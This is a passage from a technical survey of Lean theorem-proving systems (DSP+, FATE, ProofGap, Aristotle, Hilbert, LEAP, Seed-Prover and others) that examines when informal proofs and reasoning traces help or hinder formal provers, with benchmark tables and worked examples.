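Three of these models had 32 attempts at each Lean proof, and R1 had 16. An appendix to the paper lists R1's score as 14.4% instead of 10.94%, so small differences in the Lean column mean little. Because the scores are low, the hints can have reduced the number of theorems each Goedel prover proved by at most about 35 out of 320. The best system in the study, Goedel-Prover-V2, reached 21.88% using corrections from Lean, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 10.62%.

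All four models received the same kind of correct hint, so a wrong argument or missing detail can't explain why it helped two of them and hurt the others. The models themselves must differ, probably because of their training. The Goedel provers scored about 20% on five-option questions like the one about the random walk, which is what random guessing would score. Within the DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 family, fine-tuning raised the Lean score from 1.25% to 9.06%, while the multiple-choice score fell from 53.08% to 32.53%.

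Some of that fall may be due to format, since the grader accepted only an exact option letter and a model trained to write Lean may not produce one. The Goedel provers might also do badly with any unfamiliar text in the prompt. A control with an irrelevant passage of the same length would test this. Either way, these provers would be a poor choice for a pipeline that passes them a natural-language plan. The provers in *FormalMATH*, which had been trained with written solutions, made some use of them.

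### What written proofs leave out

A correct proof can still be poorly suited to Lean. *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts direct proof, in which a model looks for tactics using only the formal statement, with translation, in which it also has a written proof to follow. The paper uses miniF2F problems to show where the two approaches differ.

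One problem is to prove that *amc* + *am* + *mc* + *ac* ≤ 112 for natural numbers *a*, *m* and *c* with *a* + *m* + *c* = 12. The written proof rewrites the left side as (*a* + 1)(*m* + 1)(*c* + 1) − 13. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, the product is largest when its factors are equal, so the left side is at most 5³ − 13 = 112. To translate this proof, a model has to find that inequality in Lean's library and fit it to these expressions. The direct proof uses the fact that each number is at most 12 and has Lean check every combination, at most 13³ = 2,197 of them. This would be tedious by hand but takes only a few lines in Lean.

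In other cases the written proof is too brief. It may state that the cube root of 64 is 4 without comment, while the Lean proof needs several steps to rewrite 64 as 4³ and handle the fractional exponent. A proof that cos(π/7) − cos(2π/7) + cos(3π/7) = 1/2 multiplies the sum by 2 sin(π/7), simplifies, and divides again, leaving the reader to supply most of the trigonometry and notice that sin(π/7) is not zero.

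Wang and colleagues therefore rewrite the written proofs before translating them. They remove commentary, replace words such as "similarly" and "obviously" with explicit steps, and write a new proof if the original is not rigorous. A 7-billion-parameter model then turns the result into a chain of proof states, and DeepSeek-R1 writes the tactics that lead from one state to the next. This chain is more explicit than an ordinary sketch, which leaves Lean to compute much of each state.

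They report a higher success rate than existing methods, with fewer calls to a prover. The result is evidence that filling in omissions helps, but it does not measure the value of the written proof alone, because the rewriting, the chain of states and the repeated attempts all contribute. If variables have a small range, the system's retry prompt advises the model to ignore the written proof and check all the cases instead of translating it. When several attempts succeed, the system keeps the simplest script that proves the theorem directly from its opening state.

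Moving between two neighboring states can require proving that one implication follows from another. Such problems are rare in the training data of specialized provers. Wang and colleagues chose R1 for this stage because those provers handle them poorly.

### Correct arguments that fail in Lean

Models also fail to formalize correct arguments of their own. Jiang, He and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that created DSP, tested this in *FATE* on 200 problems in abstract and commutative algebra. Half are at the level of honors or graduate courses (FATE-H), and half are at the level of PhD qualifying exams or beyond (FATE-X).

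DeepSeek-R1 and three specialized provers had to produce a Lean proof, and all four worked out a natural-language proof first, even without instructions to do so. Experts graded the natural-language proof from one attempt per problem, and Lean checked the formal proofs from 64 attempts.

| Model | FATE-H: argument | FATE-H: Lean | FATE-X: argument | FATE-X: Lean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71% | 0% | 33% | 0% |
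| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 48% | 2% | 8% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 39% | 3% | 9% | 0% |
| Kimina-Prover | 35% | 2% | 3% | 0% |

PhD students and postdoctoral researchers in algebra scored 73% on FATE-H and 21% on FATE-X, with two and a half hours for five problems. R1's arguments were thus roughly as good as theirs, but it produced no valid Lean proofs. The scores understate the gap between R1's arguments and its Lean proofs, because R1 had 64 attempts at each Lean proof and only one at each argument.

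The experts then examined the Lean code that followed R1's 71 correct arguments on FATE-H. In 70 cases, the code used theorems or definitions that do not exist in Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, or used real ones incorrectly. It also had errors in syntax, types or proof structure in 70 cases. In 63 cases, R1 had altered the opening lines of the file. This fault was more trivial, but correcting it alone would have let few if any of the proofs pass. R1's code never departed from the argument, while DeepSeek-Prover-V2's did in three of 39 cases.

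The experts had accepted every argument, so errors in the arguments cannot explain these failures. The models also followed what they had written. Part of the problem is that a proof in ordinary mathematical language doesn't give the exact name and form of each Mathlib theorem. But an experienced Lean user could look these up, so gaps in the models' knowledge of Lean were also to blame. Jiang, He and colleagues suggest letting the models retrieve theorems and their types from the library.

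More training on Lean weakened informal reasoning. R1 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 derive from the same base model, and the prover wrote three valid Lean proofs to R1's none, but far fewer of the prover's arguments were correct. The experts found that R1 could sometimes locate a flaw in its reasoning and repair it, while the prover often started over or changed its wording without changing the logic. Jiang, He and colleagues recommend using one model for the argument and another for the formalization, as DSP+ does.

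### Proving one step of a solution at a time

In *ProofGap*, Xie, Hui and colleagues (2026) tested the steps of written solutions separately. They took 3,015 exercises with solutions published in Chinese from Demidovich's *Problems in Mathematical Analysis*, a standard collection, and derived 26,116 formal statements from them, each of which they call a proof gap. The median exercise has seven gaps.

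A language model first rewrites the solution in a restricted language that resembles mathematical prose, with phrases such as "Have" and "It suffices to prove". A parser checks the syntax, and a screening step rejects translations that lose assumptions or add unsupported conclusions. The next stage resolves ambiguities, such as whether |*x*| means the absolute value of a number or the size of a set, and which values of *x* a formula covers. It also splits compound claims, so *a* < *b* < *c* becomes *a* < *b*, *b* < *c* and *a* < *c*.

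A program then goes through the solution and keeps track of the known facts, Γ, and the current goal, *G*. Writing Γ ⊢ *P* for the task of proving *P* from Γ, it applies these rules:

- "Have *P*" creates the gap Γ ⊢ *P* and adds *P* to the known facts.
- "It suffices to prove *P*" creates the gap Γ, *P* ⊢ *G* and makes *P* the new goal.
- "We prove that *P*", followed by a separate proof, creates the gaps of that proof and then adds *P* to the known facts.
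- The end of the solution creates the gap Γ ⊢ *G*.

Suppose an exercise asks for a proof that the derivative of an even differentiable function *f* is odd. A solution might have three steps: *f*(*x*) = *f*(−*x*); differentiating both sides gives *f*′(*x*) = −*f*′(−*x*); therefore *f*′ is odd. Each step becomes a gap. In the second gap, the model receives *f*(*x*) = *f*(−*x*) as a known fact and has to prove the derivative equation in Lean. In the third, it may use both equations, even if it failed to prove them. It never receives the written solution or the hint "differentiate both sides".

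OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol translated the gaps into Lean. Other model instances reviewed the translations, and people decided the disputed cases. Every gap has a reference proof that Lean has accepted, so the steps are all true, and the models received no natural-language argument that they could misread. Their failures therefore come from the details that a correct written step omits but a formal proof must include. In analysis, these often include showing that a denominator is not zero, that a function is defined where the proof uses it, or that a series converges.

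Small provers usually could not do this work. Aesop, the search tool in DSP+, closed 9.67% of all the gaps alone, and all the study's standard tactics together closed 11.20%. Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, the best of three specialized provers on the full set, closed 35.39% in eight attempts. Its score fell to 20.43% on integrals that depend on a parameter, where a proof often has to justify exchanging a limit and an integral. *ProofGap* therefore gives the strongest support to the explanation that written arguments omit what Lean needs.

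Newer general-purpose models did much better. Xie and colleagues compared eight models on 280 gaps, each from a different exercise, and on the complete exercises.

| Model | Gaps, 1 attempt | Exercises, 1 attempt | Gaps, 8 attempts | Exercises, 8 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.29% | 12.99% | 87.86% | 21.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.50% | 8.21% | 87.86% | 13.93% |
| Kimi-K3 | 70.71% | 7.14% | 81.07% | 8.93% |
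| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52.50% | 2.86% | 67.50% | 5.00% |
| GLM-5.2 | 47.86% | 1.79% | 65.00% | 3.21% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 30.28% | 4.06% | 39.64% | 5.71% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B | 30.15% | 2.41% | 35.71% | 4.29% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 29.74% | 3.97% | 39.29% | 7.14% |

Kimi-K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, proved about 71% of the gaps but only 7% of the exercises in one attempt. One reason is that a gap comes with most of the plan. Someone has already chosen the intermediate claim, stated it formally, and supplied the earlier claims as facts. For a complete exercise, the model has only the original assumptions and must work out the rest itself.

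Errors also accumulate. If an exercise had seven gaps and Kimi-K3 had an independent 70.71% chance of closing each, it would close all seven with probability 0.7071⁷, or about 9%. That is close to its actual score on complete exercises, but the agreement is partly luck. The same calculation for Goedel-Prover-V2-8B gives 0.02%, but it proved 3.97% of the complete exercises. This estimate can be too low because some exercises are much easier than others and a model can find a shorter proof than the textbook's.

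Skill at single steps doesn't determine how well a model can assemble a proof. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 closed the same share of gaps in eight attempts, but GPT-5.6 Sol proved about 50% more exercises than Claude Opus 4.8. DeepSeek-V4-Pro closed far more gaps than the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 but proved fewer exercises.

Part of the difference may come from the length limit. Each attempt could use at most 8,192 tokens, whether the task was one gap or a complete exercise, compared with about 64,000 in *FATE*. QwQ's thinking in DSP+ would have used more than two thirds of those 8,192 tokens on an average competition problem. If thinking counts towards the limit, a general-purpose model that reasons at length could run out of tokens before it finishes the Lean proof of a whole exercise, while a single gap might still fit. Kimi-K3 might therefore prove considerably more than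 7% of the exercises with a larger limit.

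## Aristotle, Hilbert and LEAP: provers that write plans as they reason

DSP+ runs its three stages in a fixed order, so a failed search only leads to another pass with a new draft. Several later systems instead revise the existing plan when a proof fails. They need some record of the earlier reasoning to do this, and most keep one far shorter than the full trace.

### Comments that outlast the thinking

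Aristotle, a system from Harmonic, proved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad in Lean, enough for a gold medal. *Aristotle* (Harmonic team, 2025) describes a search that takes a block of Lean code and tries to replace every `sorry` with a proof. Like Aesop in DSP+, the search moves from one proof state to the next by trying tactics. A single language model, with more than 200 billion parameters in the Olympiad version, proposes the tactics and estimates which states are worth pursuing.

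At each state the model first thinks, then writes Lean tactics with informal comments among them. Later prompts leave out the thinking but include the steps that led to the current state, along with their comments. If the model treats odd and even numbers separately, for instance, a comment can preserve the reason for the split. Lean doesn't need this history, since a proof state already contains everything required to finish the proof, but the Harmonic team found that including it made the search less likely to repeat itself.

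Early in training, they forced the model to write comments. Later, the reward for finding proofs was enough to keep comments in nearly all of its output, which they take as confirmation that the comments help. This evidence is indirect, because the model could also have kept an early habit that did no harm. A run without comments would be a better test.

The system sets the thinking budget dynamically, which gives a signal of whether a particular goal needed the thinking. The Harmonic team use this signal to train only on useful traces. They don't give a detailed rule, but a possible one is to keep a long trace only when the model can't prove the goal with a smaller budget. Long traces for easier goals would add little and teach the model to waste tokens.

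For harder theorems, Aristotle puts this search inside a larger loop. A language model writes an informal proof, reorganizes it into a sequence of lemmas with very short proofs, and translates the lemma statements into Lean. The model then corrects the statements using Lean's error messages. The search tries to prove the lemmas first, then the theorem. If the theorem remains unproved, the system marks each lemma as proved or unproved and prompts the model for a new list that keeps the proved ones. The prompt includes two possible causes of the failure, an unworkable strategy and steps that are too large.

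Aristotle corrected the logic of an informal proof for Problem 4 of the 2025 Olympiad while formalizing it. The problem concerns infinite sequences of positive integers in which each term depends on the divisors of the one before. The informal proof confused strictly decreasing sequences, weakly decreasing ones and sequences that merely go down at some point. It claimed that a sequence that decreases once becomes strictly decreasing, which is possible only if it eventually becomes constant. But a strictly decreasing sequence is never constant, and an infinite sequence of positive integers cannot be strictly decreasing. Aristotle kept the main ideas, and the comments in its finished proof follow the Lean code, so they also give a corrected version of the argument.

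### Splitting the claims that resist proof

Varambally, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *HILBERT*, combine a general-purpose reasoning model, the reasoner, with a specialized Lean prover. Their system, Hilbert, works as follows:

1. The prover makes four attempts at the whole theorem.
2. If they fail, the reasoner searches Mathlib for relevant theorems and writes a detailed informal proof. With that proof still in its context, it writes a Lean sketch.
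3. The reasoner turns each claim in the sketch into a separate theorem, and Lean checks that these theorems together imply the original one.
4. The prover makes four attempts at each claim. If they fail, the reasoner judges whether the claim is true and properly stated. If it finds a fault, the system returns to step 2 with a description of it.
5. If the claim seems sound, the reasoner tries to write a short proof and revises it using Lean's errors. It stops if a failed proof is longer than 30 lines.
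6. Any claim that is still open goes back to step 2 as a theorem in its own right, up to five levels deep.

Unlike DSP+, Hilbert copies the claims out of the sketch, but Lean checks the copies. Varambally and colleagues found that the reasoner copied the claims more reliably than a program that parses the code.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the reasoner and Goedel-Prover-V2 as the prover, Hilbert solved all but two problems in the miniF2F test set (99.2%) and 462 of 660 in PutnamBench (70.0%). With the open-weight gpt-oss-120b as the reasoner, it solved only 88 PutnamBench problems, about the same share as Goedel-Prover-V2 solved without Hilbert. The choice of reasoner was therefore decisive on the harder benchmark. But the reasoner also writes the sketches, judges the claims and supplies some of the Lean proofs, so these results don't show that its informal proofs were decisive.

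LEAP, a system from Google (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026), uses the general-purpose model Gemini 3.1 Pro for every step rather than a specialized prover. For each goal, the model writes an informal proof, translates it into Lean and revises the code when Lean reports errors. If this fails, the model writes a blueprint, an informal explanation of how the goal would follow from simpler lemmas. It translates the blueprint into a Lean sketch in which only the lemmas may contain `sorry`. The procedure then repeats for each lemma.

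Before LEAP accepts new lemmas, a language-model reviewer checks whether they are relevant and easier than the goal. Lean cannot check this. In a run without the reviewer on Problem A5 of the 2025 Putnam competition, the model reduced a goal to a lemma by expanding some definitions, then reduced that lemma to the original goal by folding the definitions back. Lean accepted both reductions, and the system repeated them until its budget ran out. LEAP failed to prove A5 in eight runs without the reviewer, while the full system needed two runs.

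LEAP stores its goals and lemmas in a graph, so a lemma proved for one plan is available to all the others. Kung and colleagues tested this on Lean-IMO-Bench, their set of 30 basic and 30 advanced Olympiad-style problems. LEAP solved 83.3% of the basic problems and 56.7% of the advanced ones with the shared graph, compared with 73.3% and 40.0% without sharing. It also proved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition.

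### Models trained to write sketches

In DSP+, Hilbert and LEAP, a general-purpose model writes the sketch by following a prompt. ByteDance trained a separate model for this task in *Seed-Prover 1.5* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The system has three components: a model that writes natural-language proofs, a sketch model that turns these into Lean sketches made of lemmas, and a prover that can run Lean, search Mathlib and execute Python code.

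The sketch model learned by reinforcement learning with a reward *R* of 1 or −1:

*R* = 1 if *N* ≥ 3, *S*_FL ≥ 0 and *S*_NL ≥ 0.7, and *R* = −1 otherwise.

Here *N* is the number of lemmas, *S*_FL is Lean's score for the structure of the sketch, and *S*_NL is a language model's score for its mathematical quality. The natural-language prover first checks every lemma, and a single false one sets *S*_NL to −1, even if the rest are true. If all the lemmas pass, the judging model considers how closely the sketch follows the written proof and whether the lemmas are easier than the theorem. It also checks for problems caused by Lean's conventions, such as the one for the logarithm of 0 that made a miniF2F problem unprovable.

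A sketch built on the failed DSP+ draft for imo_1977_p6 could pass Lean's checks and still score badly under this reward, because its claims don't address the hard part of the proof.

In the full system, the prover tries to prove or disprove each lemma. If it disproves the lemma, the sketch model has to revise the sketch. If it does neither, the system writes a natural-language proof and a sketch for that lemma. The full system solved 580 of the 660 PutnamBench problems, compared with 359 for the prover alone, though Chen and colleagues did not give the two the same amount of computation.

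Seed-Prover 1.5 also proved 80% of FATE-H and 33% of FATE-X, the algebra problems on which DeepSeek-R1 and three specialized provers had almost completely failed. Its prover alone reached 57% and 10%, so much of the progress on FATE-H came from better formal proving, which included looking up theorems in Mathlib.

Meituan's LongCat team (2026) also trained a sketching model in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, but theirs receives only the problem and its formal statement, without a written proof. They trained separate experts for formalizing statements, sketching and proving, then used the experts' output to train one open-weight model with 560 billion parameters. They use sketches only for problems where attempts at a complete proof have failed. The team selected sketches for training by checking that Lean accepted them and that the theorem was unchanged. Neither check detects false lemmas, which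 Seed-Prover 1.5 penalizes. The finished model solved 97.1% of miniF2F with 72 attempts per problem and 41.5% of PutnamBench with at most 220.

### Removing the informal proof

None of these scores measures how much the informal text contributed. A system can do well because of its prover, its library search, its repeated corrections or a large budget. A few experiments come closer to measuring this by adding or removing the informal proof while leaving most of the system unchanged.

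The largest effect comes from *Numina-Lean-Agent* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which builds an agent from the programming agent Claude Code and a set of Lean tools. One of the tools is an informal prover, in which one instance of Gemini 3 Pro writes a solution, a second checks it, and the first revises it, for up to 20 rounds. The tool accepts a solution only if it passes three separate checks. The agent solved four of the 12 Putnam problems from 2025 without the informal prover and 11 with it. The last problem, A5, required handing the central lemma to a separate agent with an informal hint from GPT-5.2.

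But the main agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, so adding the informal prover also gave it a second strong model and more computation. Separating these effects from that of the written proof would require giving the agent the same help without the proof. Revision may also matter, since on Problem B4 the agent succeeded after five rounds of revising an informal solution but failed with ten independently written ones, although this is a single problem.

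In *MechMath*, Qiu, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test, with Gemini 3.1 Pro in every role. MechMath writes and checks an informal proof in much the same way, then translates it into Lean. If corrections don't fix the Lean proof, the system replaces the innermost faulty part with `sorry`, runs Lean again, and repeats until the rest compiles. Each `sorry` becomes a new subgoal. The full system solved 11 of the 12 Putnam problems, but for budget reasons Qiu and colleagues tested it without the informal proof on only the first four.

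| Problem | Cost with informal proof | Cost without | Lemmas with | Lemmas without |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A1 | $4.21 | $3.90 | 1 | 2 |
| A2 | $29.00 | unsolved | 20 | unsolved |
| A3 | $19.50 | $23.30 | 9 | 11 |
| A4 | $10.50 | $20.50 | 10 | 44 |

On A1, an easy problem, writing the informal proof slightly raised the total cost. On A4 it halved the cost, and on A2 the system failed without it. Four problems are too few for a reliable estimate, and results differ between the two Putnam experiments on which problems need an informal proof. Without one, Numina-Lean-Agent solved A2 but not A3, while MechMath solved A3 but not A2. Gemini 3.1 Pro can still reason before it writes Lean, so the test removes the written and checked proof but not all informal reasoning.

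The gain was small in an earlier experiment on easier problems. *PROOFCOMPASS* (Wischermann, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) used a Gemini reasoning model to write an informal proof for DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. The proof was often too long for the prover's context, so another Gemini model summarized it, and the summary replaced the plan the prover normally writes. This raised the miniF2F score from 51.6% to 52.9% with 128 attempts, a difference of about three problems. Since the prover would otherwise have written its own informal proof, the experiment measures how much a better plan helps compared with the prover's own.

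ProofCompass can also select up to five useful lemmas from the prover's failed attempts and have the prover work on them separately. The lemmas alone gave 53.3%, and the two kinds of help together gave 55.3%.

Kung and colleagues found no gain when they gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a correct informal proof and asked for a Lean proof in one pass. In 128 attempts, it solved 20.0% of the basic problems in Lean-IMO-Bench and 3.3% of the advanced ones, the same as without the informal proof. A single attempt with up to 20 rounds of correction from Lean solved 36.6% of the basic problems. A good plan helps little if the model cannot write valid Lean code in one try, and DeepSeek-R1 had the same difficulty with its correct arguments in algebra. An informal proof is probably more useful to systems that can fix their Lean errors, such as Numina-Lean-Agent and MechMath.

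### What each system keeps and what corrects it

| System | What it carries forward | What corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| Aristotle | Comments in the Lean code; a list of lemmas marked proved or unproved | Lean's errors and the results of the search |
| Hilbert | An informal proof for writing the sketch; then separate claims in Lean | Lean's errors and the reasoner's check of unproved claims |
| LEAP | Informal proofs and blueprints; a shared graph of lemmas | Lean's errors and a reviewing model |
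| Seed-Prover 1.5 | A natural-language proof, a sketch and the lemmas proved so far | Lean's errors and disproofs of lemmas |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | A checked informal proof; a blueprint for long projects | A verifying model and Lean's errors |
| MechMath | A checked informal proof; the parts of a failed Lean proof that compile | A verifying model and Lean's errors |
| ProofCompass | A summary of an informal proof; lemmas from failed attempts | Lean's checks and a model that selects the lemmas |

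Every system in the table uses Lean, but a failed search for a proof doesn't show whether a lemma is false or just too hard to prove. Hilbert leaves this judgment to a language model, which can be wrong. Aristotle and Seed-Prover 1.5 can also try to prove that a lemma is false, and a successful proof shows this conclusively. There is no such test for a lemma that is true but doesn't help prove the theorem, so LEAP's reviewer has to rely on judgment.

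The informal text can also change during formalization. Liu and colleagues used a blueprint of definitions, lemmas and their dependencies to formalize a recent research paper on the Brascamp–Lieb inequalities, with help from two human experts. When Lean exposed a missing assumption or a step that was too large, the agent revised the blueprint. In one case it found that a lemma needed an extra condition when the dimension was zero, and added it.

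### Keeping the raw reasoning

None of the systems in the table passes one model's full thinking to a different model. Those that use Gemini or Claude could hardly do so, since Google and Anthropic do not release their models' full thinking. The closest experiment is with Goedel-Prover-V2, which revises a failed Lean proof using Lean's error messages and its own reasoning from earlier attempts. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) reports that removing the earlier reasoning slightly lowered the miniF2F score, while removing the error messages lowered it much more.

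The old reasoning was therefore of some use beyond the failed proof, at least for the model that had written it. But it can also lead a model to stick with a bad plan. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) describes a Putnam problem on which repeated corrections kept the same flawed chain of lemmas, while starting over succeeded.

Discarding too much can also cause problems. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a team of agents that formalizes research papers. In an early version, one agent read the paper's proof and wrote a blueprint, and a second agent revised the blueprint without seeing the proof. The blueprint gradually drifted from the paper's construction and gained an invented condition that misdirected the work. The agents eventually identified the mistake, but by then the blueprint had drifted too far for them to repair it. The missing proof may not explain the whole failure, since the early version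 differed from the later one in other ways too, but an agent that sees only a condensed plan can't check it against the original proof.

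## Selecting parts of a trace: pruning failures and distilling the rest

DSP+ deletes all of a model's thinking once the draft exists. A less drastic method keeps the useful parts of a trace and removes the rest, such as abandoned approaches. The useful parts are hard to identify because a failed approach can still establish something the proof needs.

### A failed attempt that proves half the theorem

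Suppose a model has to prove that 24 divides *p*² − 1 for every prime *p* greater than 3. Its trace might run as follows:

1. Try using only the fact that *p* is odd. Then *p* − 1 and *p* + 1 are consecutive even numbers, so one of them is a multiple of 4, and 8 divides their product, *p*² − 1.
2. But 9 is odd too, and 9² − 1 = 80 is not a multiple of 24. Oddness isn't enough, so this fails.
3. Wait, try division by 3. Since 3 does not divide *p*, it divides *p* − 1 or *p* + 1, and therefore *p*² − 1.
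4. Both 8 and 3 divide *p*² − 1, and they have no common factor, so 24 divides it.

A program that removes the abandoned attempt deletes steps 1 and 2, which contain the only proof that 8 divides *p*² − 1. Step 4 still relies on that fact. In a Lean sketch, the prover would have to prove it again, which is easy here but might not be if the lost argument were several pages long.

A filter that looks only for abandoned attempts can also keep false claims. Suppose step 3 had read: "*p* leaves remainder 1 on division by 3, so 3 divides *p* − 1." This is false for *p* = 5, but the model never abandons the step, and the step's conclusion about *p*² − 1 is true. The filter would keep the false claim, and catching it requires checking the mathematics.

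### Removing failed branches

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, measured how much of a trace consists of failed attempts. They collected 16 traces per problem from each of ten reasoning models on 300 competition problems, along with traces on science questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking switched off, turned each trace into a graph of steps and marked the failed ones. The failed-step fraction is the number of failed steps divided by the total number of steps, so it would be 2/4 for the trace above.

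For all ten models, traces with a lower fraction were more often correct than other traces for the same problem. The fraction predicted correctness more consistently than trace length or the share of the trace spent on checking. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, an American competition, choosing the response with the lowest fraction out of 64 raised accuracy by roughly 5 to 13% over a random choice.

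To test whether failed attempts cause errors, Feng and colleagues edited 80 traces by DeepSeek-R1 and 160 by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They cut each trace off just after a failed branch, cut it off just before the branch, or replaced the branch with a short summary of the failure and cut the trace off there. The model then continued from the cut eight times. The table shows how often it reached the right answer.

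| Model and branch | Failed branch kept | Branch removed | Summary instead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1, first branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, first branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, last branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that a failed branch biases later reasoning even after the model has backed out of it. But they edited only traces that had ended in a wrong answer. In such traces, the average chance of recovery falls as the reasoning continues, so restarting from an earlier point should help even if the deleted text was harmless. A control that deleted equally long stretches of successful reasoning would show how much of the gain comes from restarting earlier. Editing correct traces would show how often removing a branch does damage.

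The experiment also avoids the problem with the proof about 24, because the model wrote everything after the cut anew and could derive any lost fact again. Someone who prunes a finished trace to make a draft wants to keep the later steps, which may depend on the deleted ones. The graphs could help, because they are meant to connect each step to the later steps that use it. A filter could keep any failed step that a successful one depends on, but Feng and colleagues removed whole branches.

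### Sentences that change the answer

Another way to select parts of a trace is to measure each sentence's effect on the answer. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (*Thought Anchors*, 2025) did this with a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. They chose ten problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences.

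For each sentence, they had the model continue 100 times from just after it and 100 times from just before it, where the model usually wrote something else. They set aside replacements that meant nearly the same as the original. The importance of the sentence is the difference between the two distributions of final answers:

importance = Σ *P*(*a*) log(*P*(*a*) / *Q*(*a*)),

where *P*(*a*) is the probability of answer *a* without the sentence, *Q*(*a*) is its probability with the sentence, and the sum runs over all answers. The importance is zero if the sentence makes no difference. If it raises the chance of the right answer from 30% to 60% and there is only one wrong answer, the importance is about 0.18 with natural logarithms.

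Sentences that set out a plan, express doubt or change course had more effect on average than calculations, which made up a third of all sentences. In one trace, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first calculated 20, from five digits of four bits each, and its chance of reaching the right answer fell steadily. The chance rose sharply at the thirteenth sentence, where the model switched to converting the number to decimal. This led to the correct answer, 19. The first answer was one too high because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which needs only three bits.

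The failed attempt was useful here too. It gave 20, and when the model later got 19, the discrepancy led it to recheck its arithmetic and find out why 20 was wrong.

A sentence can influence later ones without leading to a correct result. In another trace, the model counted how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. It got 89 and wrote, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." This sentence raised the probability of each of five later checking sentences by 0.25 to 0.32. But the model had counted 48 page numbers ending in 4 when there are 49, and its final answer was still wrong.

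The sentences a draft needs are also different from the most influential ones. A proof that 66666 in base 16 has 19 binary digits needs its decimal value, 419,430, and the fact that this lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹. The decision to convert to decimal helped the model find these facts but does not prove anything. The method also takes a lot of compute, since 100 continuations for each of 144 sentences come to 14,400 for one trace. This matters less for Bogdan and colleagues, who use the method to study how models reason.

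### Failed proofs in the prompt

Failed work from an earlier attempt can also mislead a model. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models a problem and a wrong solution, and asked them to check the solution before writing their own. On competition mathematics, most of the open-weight models scored around 10 to 20 percentage points lower than when they started from the problem alone. The strongest commercial models' scores fell much less. Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not remove the effect.

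They also had six models filter the wrong solution first. Each model wrote a general strategy without looking at the solution, then used the strategy to pick out the steps that seemed correct and useful. On 21 problems from a 2025 competition, average accuracy was 59% with no earlier solution, 43% to 49% (depending on the prompt) with the unfiltered one, and 58% with the filtered one. Filtering removed most of the harm, but on average the models did no better than with no earlier solution. Cheng and colleagues attribute the incomplete recovery to the models' unreliable judgment of the steps.

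The strongest evidence of harm to a formal prover comes from *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (Li and Li, 2026). Li and Li tested DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and the general-purpose Qwen3.6-27B, with its thinking disabled, each on its own set of 11 difficult miniF2F problems. In most conditions, the model made ten runs per problem, with up to 64 attempts in each, and the prompt included material from recent failed attempts. For the baseline, they calculated pass@64 from 640 independent attempts per problem.

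| Material from earlier attempts | Qwen3.6-27B | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 62.8% | 75.3% |
| Lean's errors | 63.6% | 67.3% |
| Similar errors from other problems | 57.3% | 81.8% |
| Failed proofs | 22.7% | 24.5% |
| Failed proofs and Lean's errors | 44.5% | 24.5% |
| Failed proofs and similar errors from other problems | 20.9% | 22.7% |

DeepSeek-Prover succeeded in 24.5% of its runs when it could see its failed proofs, whether or not it also saw the errors. With only the errors, it did almost as well as with fresh attempts. For Qwen, seeing errors from the same problem recovered about half of the loss, while errors from other problems did not help. Each model was tested on only 11 problems, so Qwen's remaining 18-point deficit could be due to chance, but DeepSeek-Prover's 51-point deficit is well outside the margin of error.

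Each model built up its own history, so the failed proofs differed between conditions. Prompt length also differed. For DeepSeek-Prover, prompts with failed proofs and errors averaged about 9,700 tokens, compared with 146 for a fresh attempt, so length alone might hurt performance.

To address this, Li and Li ran a second experiment with one fixed failed proof and four attempts per problem. DeepSeek-Prover solved 35 of 137 problems when told only that an earlier attempt had failed, 14 when the prompt included its own failed proof, and 33 when the prompt included a failed proof of another theorem. A long block of Lean in the prompt is therefore not enough to cause the drop. When shown its own failed proof, the model copied it exactly in 61% of attempts, but the experiment does not establish that copying caused the lower score.

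Some of the effects also depend on the version of Lean. In the second experiment, Qwen's loss came mainly from 50 failed proofs written in obsolete Lean 3 syntax, which the model imitated. DeepSeek-Prover had learned an older version of Mathlib, in which all the names that Lean rejected in its fixed failed proofs were valid. An error message that flags an unknown name helps little if the model doesn't know the current name.

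### Notes between rounds

*A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result for a stronger model. On a random sample of 100 PutnamBench problems, Claude Opus 4.5 solved far more by revising its latest failed attempt with Lean's feedback than by making independent attempts. Revision helped more than any other component added to the system.

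Both results can be right. A small model often solved Li and Li's problems within 64 fresh attempts, so starting over was a good strategy. On the harder Putnam problems, Opus rarely produced a complete proof in one go, however many times it tried. Requena and colleagues also let it leave `sorry` in unfinished places, and Lean then returned the goals it still had to prove there. A failed attempt like this can be a half-finished proof, so discarding it would lose progress.

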